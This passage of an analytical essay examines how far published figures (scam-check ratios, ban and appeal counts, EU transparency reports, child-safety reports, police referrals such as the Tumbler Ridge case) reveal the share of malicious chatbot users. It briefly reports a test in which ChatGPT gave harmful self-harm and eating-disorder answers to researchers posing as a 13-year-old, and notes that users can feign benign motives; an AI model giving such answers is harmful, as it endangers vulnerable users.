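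The ratio may also be too high because scam checks are easier to recognise. A person who pastes in a message and asks "Is this a scam?" states their purpose, but a scammer can ask for a translation without revealing theirs. If OpenAI's method found 90% of the scam checks but only 30% of the scammers' requests, an observed ratio of three to one would mean that the two were equally common. False positives could instead make the ratio too low, for instance if the method counted pasted scam messages as attempts at fraud.

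OpenAI did not explain how it made the estimate. For others to check it, the company would have to publish both counts, the unit, the period, the range that "up to" stands for, and separate error rates for each category. It would also have to say how it drew the sample and whether it included banned accounts. Its definitions would have to settle whether a scam centre's work schedule counts as use for scams. They would also have to cover a fraudster who pastes in his own draft to see whether ChatGPT recognises it, since this would look exactly like a scam check. OpenAI has some interest in a flattering answer, since the figures appeared in the newsletter announcing a campaign to teach older Americans to check for scams with AI.

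### The same request with two motives

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a set of identically worded requests that differ only in motive. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o write neutral queries, each with a harmless scenario and a malicious one. In one pair, a camper and a person planning to destroy evidence both ask how to make fire without matches. In another, an IT specialist and a hacker both ask how companies prevent network intrusions.

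Six people labelled the motive in each scenario for 280 queries. The researchers kept a query only if at least five of the six agreed on the motive and GPT-4o, acting as a judge, gave the same label. Of the 280 queries, 45 passed. Even when the labellers had a description of the user's situation, their labels often failed to meet that standard. This was partly deliberate, because the researchers told GPT-4o to make the two scenarios as similar as possible and not to state the intent outright.

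A classifier that sees only the query must give both versions the same label, so it will be right in exactly half of the 90 cases, however well it understands the text. It also flags the same share of malicious cases as of harmless ones, so Se + Sp − 1 equals zero. The Rogan–Gladen correction divides by that quantity and is therefore undefined.

For the main experiment, 480 people in the United States each played eight short roles, four harmless and four malicious. The experiment used 20 of the queries, and participants rated a prepared answer in each role, which produced 3,840 ratings. The role had almost no effect on the ratings, which depended most on whether the chatbot answered as the participant expected. An answer that kept to generalities cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal.

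An angry reply to a refusal would be a poor clue to malicious intent. In an experiment by Zheng and colleagues, participants in malicious roles reacted somewhat worse to refusals than other participants did, but the role explained very little of the variation. Real fraudsters may behave differently, and the researchers couldn't confirm that people stayed in their roles. The experiment also can't be used to estimate how common malice is, because the researchers made half of the roles malicious.

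The researchers also gave the queries to nine language models. When a prompt included the motive, the models often helped the harmless user and refused or deflected the malicious one. Outside an experiment, a user who plans to burn evidence can leave that motive out of the prompt.

### A rule for answering is not a finding about users

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Claude should behave, includes a thought experiment for cases where Claude can't tell what a user intends. Claude should imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message, which asks what household chemicals combine to make a dangerous gas. A few may want to hurt someone, but Anthropic supposes that most are curious or asking for safety reasons. The information is easy to find, so telling everyone what not to mix helps many people and gives little help to anyone who intends harm. Because so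 many people send similar messages, Anthropic treats the choice of answer as a policy for the whole group.

If the message asks for detailed step-by-step instructions for making the gas at home, Claude should be more hesitant. Fewer people worried about their cleaning cupboard would write that, so *b* falls and the malicious share of senders rises.

The right policy depends on the stakes as well as on that share. Let *s* be the malicious share of senders, *B* the average benefit of an answer to a harmless sender, and *H* the average extra harm from answering a malicious one. Answering does more good than harm if (1 − s)B is greater than sH, which means:

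s < B ÷ (B + H)

If *H* is a million times *B*, Claude should answer only if fewer than about one sender in a million is malicious. If *H* is a quarter of *B*, answering is worthwhile even when almost 80% of senders are malicious. Anthropic reaches both conclusions in the constitution without such a formula. Claude should decline some tasks even if only one user in a million could use them to harm others, and it can carry out other tasks even if most of the people asking want to misuse them.

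A chatbot's refusals don't show what share of its users are malicious. A model that refuses every question about making nerve agents may be refusing mostly chemistry students. Anthropic is probably right that most people who ask about dangerous gases are harmless, but this is a premise of the thought experiment in its constitution, which offers no data for it.

OpenAI's statements about assuming good intent describe a starting assumption, and they aren't evidence that the company has found its users to be harmless. Similarly, a court that presumes each defendant innocent isn't estimating how many of them are. *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) listed "Assume best intentions from the user or developer" among the default behaviours for OpenAI's models, and the *Model Spec* (2025) still referred to a principle of assuming best intentions. In *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the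 company wrote, "We assume the best of our users". It added in the same sentence that it acts when it detects a possible plan for violence, and the post also describes automated systems that look for signs of misuse in what users write and do. Those systems aren't evidence that most users are malicious either, since even a very small number of violent users would justify them.

Users sometimes explain why they are asking. Claude usually can't verify these explanations, but Anthropic allows it to consider them. By Bayes' rule, an explanation is evidence of harmless intent if harmless users give it more often than malicious ones do. Saying "I'm a security tester" helps only while few attackers say it, and more of them will once they learn that it works. An admission of harmful intent is much stronger evidence. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks how to whittle a knife in order to kill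 their sister. Claude should refuse, and may stay wary even if the user then claims to have been joking. Some people who write such things are joking, so even an admission doesn't prove intent.

### What patterns across conversations and accounts add

A provider can also look at the rest of an account's history, not just one message. If each new piece of evidence is independent of the others, its ratio a/b multiplies the odds again. For example, if the odds start at 1 to 199 and an account does two unrelated things that are each twenty times as common among malicious users as among other users, the odds of malicious intent rise to about 2 to 1.

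| Pieces of evidence | Odds of malice | Probability of malice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 199 | 0.5% |
| One | 20 to 199 | 9.1% |
| Two | 400 to 199 | 66.8% |
| Three | 8,000 to 199 | 97.6% |

Repetition alone is much weaker evidence than this. A crime novelist who asks one question about poisons will probably ask thirty more for the same book. The later questions add almost nothing to the first, so multiplying the odds thirty times would wrongly make it look certain that she was planning a murder. The most useful evidence is something the innocent explanation doesn't predict. If she asked where her husband's pills were made and whether his doctor would order a blood test, the novel would no longer explain all her questions.

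Coordination between accounts can be evidence of this kind. Every conversation in the search-spam network that Anthropic found with Clio stayed within the rules. Many small businesses ask for keywords too, but that wouldn't explain why so many accounts asked about one topic. Tamkin and colleagues report a second network whose accounts used the same complicated prompt to get sexually explicit role play. Anthropic prohibits explicit content but doesn't usually remove an account for a single violation. It removed these accounts because they were working together. Clio groups conversations by meaning, so it also caught several attempts whose format varied too much for a text-matching search to find.

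In the search-spam case, even a perfect reader going through conversations one at a time would have missed the abuse. The case is weaker evidence of malice, because the people behind the network probably wanted visitors and advertising money, and any harm they did was to make search results slightly worse for everyone. Accounts can also look coordinated for innocent reasons, such as when thirty pupils with the same homework send nearly identical questions on the same evening.

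OpenAI's investigators also rely more on patterns of behaviour than on single exchanges. The Russian-speaking malware developer used a small number of accounts and kept revising the same code across conversations, which suggested ongoing development rather than casual testing. Investigators had to consider a group of Korean-language accounts together, because each seemed to stick to one job, such as converting a browser extension or setting up a private network, and might have passed for an ordinary programmer's. Many of them were active in the same narrow time windows, and their combined work overlapped with a known campaign against South Korean diplomatic missions.

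In some cases, the decisive evidence came from outside the chatbot. In one case, someone had reportedly sent phishing messages from an email address also used to register a ChatGPT account. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with AI-generated posts on social media and led to a group of ChatGPT accounts that promoted a self-described expert community in Israel while hiding their Russian origin. Judged by the chats alone, much of that work might have looked like marketing.

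Even a complete account history may cover only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform and that operators may use different AI models at different stages. If a fraudster writes his scripts with one chatbot and translates them with another, the second provider sees only the translations. Pattern evidence reveals some malicious users whom no content label would catch, but it works best on people who reuse their methods, run many accounts or leave traces in public, rather than on a man who asks two bland questions about where his former girlfriend works.

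### Context and surveillance

The obvious objection to using more context is that it requires more surveillance. To judge intent from patterns, a provider has to link a person's conversations, store them for longer and sometimes have staff read them. Most of the people affected will be harmless. In the scam-question table, checking the history of everyone who asked would mean examining about ten innocent people for each fraudster in the first row and about a thousand in the last. Because novelists, journalists and victims of abuse write alarming things more often than people who want recipes, they would bear more of the burden, and some might stop asking.

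Tamkin and colleagues accept part of this objection: tools like Clio could be misused against privacy or civil liberties, and users may find them invasive however careful the company is. They reply that Clio works mainly from summaries, doesn't support analysis by geography and restricts who can see the results. They also argue that the public needs information about misuse that is hard to get any other way. These arguments are convincing for the published statistics on how people use Claude, but less so for judging individuals, because Anthropic's safety work uses Clio without some of its privacy protections.

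Context also protects innocent people. A system that looks only at single messages will keep flagging a novelist, while someone who reads the whole conversation can see that she is writing a book. OpenAI gives this as a reason for human review, since automated systems may pick up signs of danger without "fully capturing intent or nuance". Its reviewers can dismiss a case as low risk, and users can appeal against a ban. Tamkin and colleagues likewise report that Anthropic takes no automatic action based on Clio's clusters alone. Both companies describe limits on what reviewers may see, but outsiders cannot check how well those limits work. The decision to tell the police about a user, which was the issue in the Tumbler Ridge case in Canada, is separate and has a higher threshold.

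How much surveillance is justified also depends on its purpose. A provider would have to monitor everyone to stop every fraudster, but it could estimate how many there are by drawing 5,000 accounts at random, having a small team read a month of each one's history, and publishing only the totals. If 0.5% of users were malicious and the team could recognise them, it would find about 25, enough to put the share between roughly 0.3% and 0.7%. Nearly 5,000 harmless people would still have strangers reading their chats. Asking permission first would be fairer to them, but malicious users could refuse, so the estimate would have the same weakness as one based on donated conversations.

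## Reading counts of banned accounts

No provider has published a random sample of that kind. Anthropic does publish the number of accounts it bans in each half-year, on its Transparency Hub website. It reported 1.1 million banned accounts for the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025), 690,000 for the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, August 2025) and 1.45 million for the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). For the first half of 2026 it reported 11.4 million, nearly eight times as many as in the previous half-year (Anthropic, July 2026).

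| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Reversals | Appeals per ban | Reversals per appeal | Reversals per ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–Dec 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| Jan–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–Dec 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| Jan–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

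(Anthropic rounds its counts, so the percentages are approximate.)

### What could explain the jump to 11.4 million

Leaving mistakes aside, the number of bans is the product of three quantities:

banned accounts = all accounts × share of accounts that break a rule × share of rule-breaking accounts that the provider catches and bans

If each of these three factors doubled, bans would rise eightfold. The first and third can grow without any change in how people behave, and the second includes rule-breaking of every kind. The totals can also fall for reasons unrelated to malice. They dropped by 37% between the second half of 2024 and the first half of 2025, but this doesn't show that the number of malicious Claude users fell by as much.

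Growth in the number of users could account for much of the jump, but Anthropic's ban reports don't include a user total. Revenue gives a rough idea of how fast the business grew. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026), the company took in $1.38 billion in the third quarter of 2025. Its figures for 2026 imply an average of about $8.1 billion a quarter in the first half of the year, nearly six times as much. The number of accounts may not have grown at the same rate, since existing customers may have spent more and free accounts bring in no revenue.

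Better detection raises the count even if users' behavior doesn't change. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors it had expanded its systems in August and September 2026 to spot more violations. The expansion came too late to affect the 11.4 million, but it will probably raise the total for the second half of the year.

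Automated sign-ups can inflate the count because one operator can open thousands of accounts. *Anthropic Identifies Illicit Campaigns Targeting Its AI Models* (Miller, 2026) reports that Anthropic accused three AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. If Anthropic banned all of those accounts, the three companies added an average of about 8,000 bans each to its totals. At that rate, about 1,400 operators could produce 11.4 million bans.

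Some bans are based on where people live or how old they are. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in every country, and its consumer terms require users to be adults, so a 16-year-old who asks for help with algebra can lose her account. In October 2026, Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) described complaints from people who had lost access after proving their identity with Russian documents. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) reported that one was a paying subscriber in New Zealand. Anthropic has not confirmed that nationality was the reason, but if it was, these bans are not evidence of malice. They also came after the period covered by the 11.4 million figure.

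The stated grounds for bans have also become broader. Both 2025 updates cite only the Usage Policy, while both 2026 updates add the consumer and commercial terms of service and the Supported Region Policy. This wording first appeared in January 2026, alongside the total of 1.45 million, so it can't by itself explain the jump that came afterwards. Anthropic may have enforced the extra rules much harder in 2026, or it may have been counting such bans all along without mentioning them. *AI Giant Bans Users Who Bully Its Chatbot* (Kimmins, 2026) describes a later policy against repeatedly abusing Claude, so future totals could include people banned for insulting a chatbot.

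There may also have been more malicious users. Nothing in the published figures rules that out, and nothing in them requires it.

Appeals rose from about 52,000 to 398,000, almost in proportion to bans. If the ten million extra bans had all been of accounts that programs opened and nobody cared about, appeals should have stayed near 52,000. So either many of the extra accounts belonged to people who wanted them back, or the operators of fake accounts appealed too. Separating the effects of user growth, detection, region and age checks, and malice would require a breakdown of bans by reason, which Anthropic doesn't publish.

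### What appeals can show about mistakes

Of the 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, 42,000 succeeded. That is 10.6% of appeals and 0.4% of bans, but neither percentage is the rate of wrongful bans.

The 10.6% covers only people who appealed. They may be more likely than other banned users to be innocent, though appealing takes a scammer little effort. The 0.4% is skewed the other way because it counts all of the roughly 11 million unappealed bans as correct. Many wrongly banned people will have opened an account with a competitor instead of appealing.

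The true rate depends mostly on how many wrongly banned users appeal. If reviewers reverse 70% of the wrongful bans they look at and never reverse a correct one, then 42,000 reversals mean that 60,000 wrongly banned users appealed.

| Share of wrongly banned users who appeal | Wrongful bans in total | Share of all bans |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60,000 | 0.5% |
| 10% | 600,000 | 5.3% |
| 2% | 3 million | 26% |

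All three rows fit Anthropic's published figures equally well. The real situation is more complicated than any of them, because some appeals will concern bans from the previous half-year, and one person may appeal more than once. A reversal can also mean that the user supplied new information or that the company gave them a second chance.

The Chinese-language article *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (新智元, 2026) takes the failure of nine in ten appeals as proof that Anthropic bans people indiscriminately. Careless reviewers would produce a low success rate, but so would careful bans that left reviewers little to correct. For the same reason, Anthropic couldn't use the 99.6% of bans that stood as proof of its accuracy. The article also assumes that most of those who appealed were developers and other heavy users, which Anthropic's figures don't support.

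The success rate of appeals has tripled from 3.3% in the second half of 2025. Anthropic may have made more mistakes or become better at correcting them. It may also have issued more bans that users can easily contest. A ban for being under age, for example, is easier to contest than a ban for fraud based on a list of victims, because an adult can show an identity card.

Even the exact rate of wrongful bans wouldn't give the share of banned users who are malicious, because some bans are correct under the rules even though the user meant no harm. Examples include bans on a 16-year-old and on a student who connects from an unsupported country.

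### Why bans divided by users is not a share of people

Someone who wants a percentage might divide the number of bans by the number of active users. For example, dividing Anthropic's 11.4 million bans by an invented figure of 50 million users in an average month gives a ratio of 22.8%.

| Correction | Numerator | Denominator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.4 million bans | 50 million monthly users | 22.8% |
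| Leave out 8 million accounts banned before they sent a message | 3.4 million accounts | 50 million | 6.8% |
| Count people, at five accounts each | 680,000 people | 50 million | 1.4% |
| Leave out the half who broke a rule without meaning harm | 340,000 people | 50 million | 0.7% |
| Count everyone who used the service in the six months | 340,000 people | 100 million | 0.3% |

The last correction is necessary because bans accumulate over six months. With other assumptions the corrections could be much smaller, and some corrections would raise the share instead of lowering it. The table includes only malicious users whom the provider caught. If it caught one in ten, the true share would be 3.4%.

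In one extreme case, Facebook's enforcement report for the first quarter of 2019 listed about 2.2 billion disabled fake accounts, when the company had about 2.4 billion monthly users. The first figure is more than 90% of the second, yet Facebook estimated that about 5% of its monthly active accounts were fake. Most of the disabled accounts had lasted only minutes, so they never became active users.

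As part of its share offering, Anthropic estimated that customers it had identified as breaking its usage policies or commercial terms generated 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. That is about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion of the $33.2 billion total reported by EconoTimes. Because the percentage is a share of revenue rather than users, a company that spends millions on copying Claude counts for more than thousands of small-time fraudsters, and scammers on free accounts aren't counted at all. The estimate also leaves out violations that Anthropic hasn't found. The company expects to revise it as monitoring improves and, according to EconoTimes, warns that some offenders may return through replacement accounts.

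### Reports under the Digital Services Act

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page has figures for government data requests and child-safety reports, but no worldwide total of banned accounts. For enforcement in general, it links to the reports that the EU's Digital Services Act requires. These use standard templates and sort a provider's actions by type of violation, method of detection and kind of restriction, which is more detail than Anthropic's half-yearly totals. But they were designed for services that host other people's content, and they fit chatbots badly.

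Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only the features of Claude.ai that fall under the act, from May to December 2025. The overview doesn't list these features, though it describes blocking illegal web addresses in search results and taking action against accounts. Anthropic also says the reporting templates don't always suit a service like Claude. The report therefore can't be used to work out how many of the 1.45 million bans worldwide took place in Europe.

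OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* has a wider scope, covering EU users of ChatGPT, its search function, the customised versions of ChatGPT known as GPTs, a developer forum and the video generator Sora 1. But two counting rules described in the letter make the figures unsuitable for counting people. If OpenAI removes a file and closes the account that uploaded it, the report counts two actions. OpenAI also records warnings as "suspension" of the service, so a user who was warned and kept chatting can appear among the suspensions.

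The division between illegal content and breaches of a company's own terms is also of limited use. In its report for 2024, OpenAI explains that it checks content against its own rules first, and considers the law only if the content passes and somebody has alleged that it is illegal. Everything it moderated on its own initiative that year therefore counted as a breach of its terms, including any child abuse images, so a zero in the column for illegal content reflects the order of the checks. The same report offers some reassurance about accuracy, since people typically review violations that can lead to an account's closure, and people also review appeals.

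The reports also count notices, which are complaints from users and outside organisations. OpenAI sorts these by what the complainant alleged, even if its reviewers later found a different violation or none. A notice may not concern a malicious user at all. *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes a test in which researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate posed as a 13-year-old girl from Dublin, obtained harmful answers about self-harm and eating disorders, and reported them through OpenAI's form. The chatbot was at fault, so even if OpenAI counted the reports correctly, they would be twenty notices about harmful content in which no user meant harm.

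Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that ChatGPT faces stricter duties from January 2027, including independent audits. An auditor could check how OpenAI arrives at its numbers, at least for the search function.

### How social media companies measure prevalence

Social media companies also publish counts of removed posts and closed accounts, and those counts have the same weaknesses. But some companies also estimate how common violations are by having reviewers judge the content seen in a random sample of views. YouTube used this method to estimate that 0.16% to 0.18% of views in the last quarter of 2020 went to videos that broke its rules. Pinterest's daily sampling works on the same principle.

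Unlike a count of bans, a random sample includes violations the company's detectors missed. If YouTube made its detectors twice as sensitive, removals would rise sharply, but the prevalence estimated from the sample would rise only if people were seeing more forbidden videos. A chatbot provider could make a similar estimate by having reviewers judge a random sample of accounts, including any it later banned.

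A chatbot provider would need a different unit, though. Counting views makes sense for a video because each viewer may be harmed by it. A chatbot's answer usually has one reader, the person who asked for it, and if that person is a fraudster, the harm happens later, to someone else. Because intent is harder to judge than the content of a video, the provider would need to report how many accounts its reviewers couldn't classify, as well as how many they thought malicious.

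### What an informative disclosure would include

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor proposed transparency reports for chatbots, modelled on those for social media. For each kind of harmful output, companies would publish a definition, the detection method and how often the harm occurred in the period. They would also describe their safeguards and enforcement and analyse how well these work. Anthropic's half-yearly totals fall well short of this because they don't separate violations by kind.

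Estimating the share of malicious users would take some further figures.

| What the provider would publish | What it would settle |
|---|---|
| Bans by reason, with region, age and payment problems listed separately | How many bans have anything to do with harm |
| Bans by number of messages sent, including none | How many banned accounts anybody used |
| An estimate of how many people or groups were behind the banned accounts | Whether a few operators account for most bans |
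| Different accounts active in the same six months | A denominator for the same period as the bans |
| Intent labels for a random sample of active accounts, with error rates and a share for "can't tell" | The prevalence of malicious intent, including users whom the provider hasn't caught |
| A second review of randomly chosen bans | The rate of wrongful bans, whether or not people appeal |
| A sample from the previous period, labelled by the new method | Whether a rise comes from users or from detection |

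Estimating the share of wrongful bans would take little work. If reviewers re-examined 2,000 random bans and found 5% of them wrongful, the margin of error would be about one percentage point either way, far narrower than the range of 0.5% to 26% in the table on appeals. The reviewers shouldn't know who made the original decision, and the provider would have to keep enough of each record for them to judge it. The estimate of how many people are behind the accounts would be much rougher, because operators of fake accounts work hard to make them look unrelated.

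Narayanan and Kapoor expected providers to raise the familiar worries about competitors and bad publicity, and also to object to the risk of lawsuits and the cost of expert reviewers and of covering many languages. They replied that companies already employ moderators who do similar work, and that staying silent would damage a company's reputation once transparency became normal. The cost argument is weaker now because language models can do much of the first sorting. A more serious worry is that very detailed figures could show offenders which kinds of abuse go unnoticed, but a provider could publish broad categories and leave out its detection methods.

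Embarrassment is probably the larger obstacle, and publishing only ban totals makes it worse. A provider that starts looking harder for fraud will report more bans, and may seem to have more criminals among its users than a competitor that barely looks. If providers published prevalence estimates from random samples, catching more people would not by itself make a provider look worse.

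## Reading child-safety reports, police referrals and threat reports

Some banned users have done far worse than break a provider's rules. Providers report suspected child sexual exploitation to a clearing house in the United States, alert the police to users who seem about to hurt somebody, and publish threat reports on selected malicious operations. Most of these cases probably involve real abuse, which can't be assumed of bans in general. But the counts also depend on what the law requires, what software can detect and how many staff are available to review conversations, so they can change a lot even if users' behaviour doesn't.

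### Child-safety reports

American companies that become aware of suspected child sexual abuse images, online enticement of children or child sex trafficking on their services must report it to the CyberTipline. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit, has run the CyberTipline since 1998 and passes the reports to police around the world. Using NCMEC's list of known abuse images to search for more is voluntary, and a company that doesn't search will have little to report. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, 78 of the more than 2,000 companies registered to send reports have access to the list.

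The list consists of hashes, which are short codes calculated from files and used to identify copies of an image. NCMEC's analysts review an image at least three times before they add its hash, so a match is strong evidence that an uploaded file shows abuse. To find images that aren't on the list, a company needs a classifier, which makes more mistakes. Hash matching can't detect a written conversation about how to win a child's trust, because the conversation contains no image.

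OpenAI sent 947 CyberTipline reports in the first half of 2024. It reported 75,027 for the first half of 2025 and 126,597 for the first half of 2026. The first increase, nearly eightyfold, is far too large for user growth alone to explain. Even if ChatGPT's weekly users had grown tenfold in that year, reports per user would still have risen about eightfold.

Image uploads and better detection are more plausible causes of the increase in reports than an eightfold rise in offending. Hash-matching software has nothing to compare when a chatbot accepts only text, so each new feature that accepts images makes new reports possible. A company that scans more uploads, or hires more people to check them, will also report more. The totals don't show how much of the increase came from each of these causes or from a real increase in abuse.

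User growth explains much more of the second increase. Reports rose by 69% between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while ChatGPT's weekly users grew from about 700 million in July 2025 to more than a billion a year later. Users therefore grew by at least 43%, so reports per user rose by at most about 18%. A modest improvement in detection or a few persistent uploaders could explain that rise.

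The number of reports can also differ from the number of people reported. OpenAI says it may send several reports about the same user or image, for instance when the image turns up in more than one place. It sends further reports when it has more information about the most serious cases, such as the ongoing abuse of a child. But a single report can contain many images.

If each of the 126,597 reports concerned a different person, they would equal 0.013% of a billion weekly users, or about one in 7,900. The true share of users reported is presumably lower, because some people were reported more than once and because more people use ChatGPT over six months than in any one week. But the reports cover only people OpenAI caught, and the number who escaped detection could be much larger.

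Anthropic breaks its total down by how it found the material, which makes the effect of the tools easier to see.

| How Anthropic found the material, January–June 2026 | Reports | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Match with a known image | 12,614 | 84% |
| Classifier for new images | 2,018 | 13% |
| Grooming, enticement, trafficking or imminent danger to a child | 193 | 1% |
| Not in any published category | 254 | 2% |
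| Total | 15,079 | 100% |

The third row doesn't show that grooming is rare among Claude's users. Anthropic describes hash-matching and classifiers for images that people upload to its own services, and tools built for images are unlikely to find much grooming. The 193 reports could be most of what there was or a tiny part of it.

Someone who uploads a known abuse image is very probably an offender. He may be seeking his own gratification rather than the child's suffering, but few people would accept a definition of malice that excluded him. Still, these reports can account for only a small fraction of Anthropic's bans. If each of the 15,079 reports had led to a ban on a different account, those bans would make up about one in 750 of the 11.4 million in the same half-year.

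OpenAI sent more than eight times as many reports as Anthropic, but ChatGPT may have many more users who upload pictures, or OpenAI may be better at finding abuse. The difference therefore doesn't mean that ChatGPT's users are eight times as likely to offend.

National totals are also a poor measure of how many people misuse chatbots. NCMEC received 1.5 million reports with a link to generative AI in 2025. More than 1.1 million of them came from Amazon AI Services, which had found suspected abuse images in datasets for training AI. Those reports contained no usable information about an offender or a victim, and they did not concern anyone's use of a chatbot. In a little over 182,000 of the other reports, about 12% of the total, offenders possessed AI-generated abuse material, made it or tried to make it. This smaller figure still counts reports rather than people, and it covers AI tools of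 every kind.

A change in the law can affect the number of reports as much as a change in software. Reports of child sex trafficking rose by 323% in 2025, and reports of online enticement rose by 158%. NCMEC attributes part of both increases to the REPORT Act, a 2024 law that required companies to report these crimes for the first time. It believes the trafficking figures now more realistically reflect what was already happening.

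### The Tumbler Ridge case

Companies report child abuse images because the law requires it, but OpenAI uses its own criteria to decide whether to report a user who seems likely to attack somebody. Automated systems flag the account, trained staff read the conversation in context, and a small number of cases go to a more detailed investigation. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others. That decision depends heavily on how it interprets "imminent" and "credible", as became clear after an attack in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

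In June 2025, a user described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days, and an automated system flagged the account. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that about a dozen employees discussed the case. Some urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, but the managers decided against it. OpenAI banned the account. On 10 February 2026, eight people died and at least 25 were wounded in a shooting in Tumbler Ridge. The police named the user, by then 18, as the suspect. She died at the scene, apparently by suicide.

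Two weeks later, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's minister for AI that the company had not seen "credible and imminent planning" in June 2025. She said it had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may not mention the target, means and timing of an attack even when one is close, and that it would have reported the account under the new criteria. She also disclosed that the attacker had used a second account. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but it discovered this account only after the attacker's name became public.

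OpenAI recorded the case as one ban and no referral. Under the later criteria, the same conversation would have led to one ban and one referral, and perhaps two of each if the company had noticed the second account.

Even people who had read the messages disagreed about them. According to The Next Web (2026), some employees saw signs of "an imminent risk of serious harm to others", while OpenAI's leaders applied a higher threshold. Outsiders can't judge who was right, because OpenAI has never released the conversation. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, reports that the company refused the British Columbia government's request for it. The province sued OpenAI in San Francisco in September 2026, alleging that the company's reviewers recommended telling the police and that its leadership overruled them. No court has tested the claim.

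The case doesn't show how often violent messages lead to violence, since people know about this account because of what its owner went on to do. OpenAI could count the other users who wrote something similar in the same month, and possibly none of them hurt anyone.

### From a few dozen referrals to hundreds

The Wall Street Journal had earlier reported that OpenAI made between 15 and 30 referrals to the police a year. On 30 October 2026, the company disclosed that it had made more than 200 between July and September. That is a rate of more than 800 a year, over 26 times the top of the earlier range, and ChatGPT's audience hasn't grown nearly that much.

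A looser threshold could account for the whole jump, even if users' behavior had not changed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reviewers examine 1,000 accounts that describe violence each quarter. Five of the users name a target, a weapon and a date, and another 200 write things that are alarming but vague. If the company requires all three details, it will make five referrals a quarter. If it drops that requirement and refers the vague cases too, it will make 205.

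Old cases may have added to the total too. The Logic's *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* reports that Canadian minister Evan Solomon asked OpenAI to look again at a year of flagged messages. Solomon said OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told him such reassessments were already under way. If OpenAI reports an old account after a second look, the referral counts towards the quarter in which the company made it, even if the user has written nothing for months.

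Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company didn't disclose a figure for any earlier quarter, the countries involved, how many referrals led to arrests, or how many users or conversations the referrals came from. If ChatGPT has about a billion weekly users, 200 referrals in a quarter is one for every five million users. This rate greatly understates how many people contemplate violence, because it leaves out everyone whose messages OpenAI missed or judged not to be urgent.

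A referral also doesn't establish what the user intended. OpenAI says referrals help to disrupt violent plots, and it supported this by linking to a news report about a farmer in Brazil. The authorities accused him of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which sent it to Brazil. The farmer spent 54 days in custody before his release on 13 August with an electronic bracelet. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that investigators received only the farmer's messages, not ChatGPT's replies.

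The dates also put his arrest around 20 June, so OpenAI must have made this referral before the quarter in which it counted more than 200 referrals. It is an example of what a referral can lead to, but it isn't part of that total.

OpenAI also publishes how often police and governments ask it for data about users, and these figures are easy to confuse with referrals. It received 309 such requests in the second half of 2025 and 794 in the first half of 2026. In these cases the authorities approach the company, often about someone they are already looking into. That person may have committed a crime that didn't involve ChatGPT. One request can also cover several accounts. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed basic data on 307 accounts in response to 146 requests.

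### How much can people read?

Human reviewers handle every referral for violence, so the number of reviewers limits the number of referrals. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that is responsible for millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing ones. OpenAI's April 2026 account of the process explains what reviewers look for and how the company protects users' privacy, but it doesn't give the number of reviewers or the share of flags they read.

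Some rough arithmetic shows why capacity matters. ChatGPT handled about 18 billion messages a week in July 2025. If software flagged only one message in 100,000, that would be 180,000 flags a week. A reviewer who reads the surrounding conversation might get through 100 a day, or 500 in a working week, so the company would need 360 reviewers. With 36, nine flags in ten would go unread. (Only the volume of messages is a real figure.)

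In that situation, the number of confirmed cases would depend mainly on the size of the team. Hiring another 36 people would roughly double it, even if users' behavior stayed the same. The company could also clear the backlog by making the software less sensitive, so that it flagged only as many cases as the staff could review, but it would then miss some real threats. O'Leary promised that OpenAI would periodically reassess the thresholds its automated systems use for violence, which may also change the number of flags.

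Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks*, describes further safeguards that will let ChatGPT end a chat when a user seems fixated on hurting someone. If this happens several times, OpenAI may pause the account. Ending chats early might prevent harm, but it would also give reviewers less to read when they judge whether a threat is serious.

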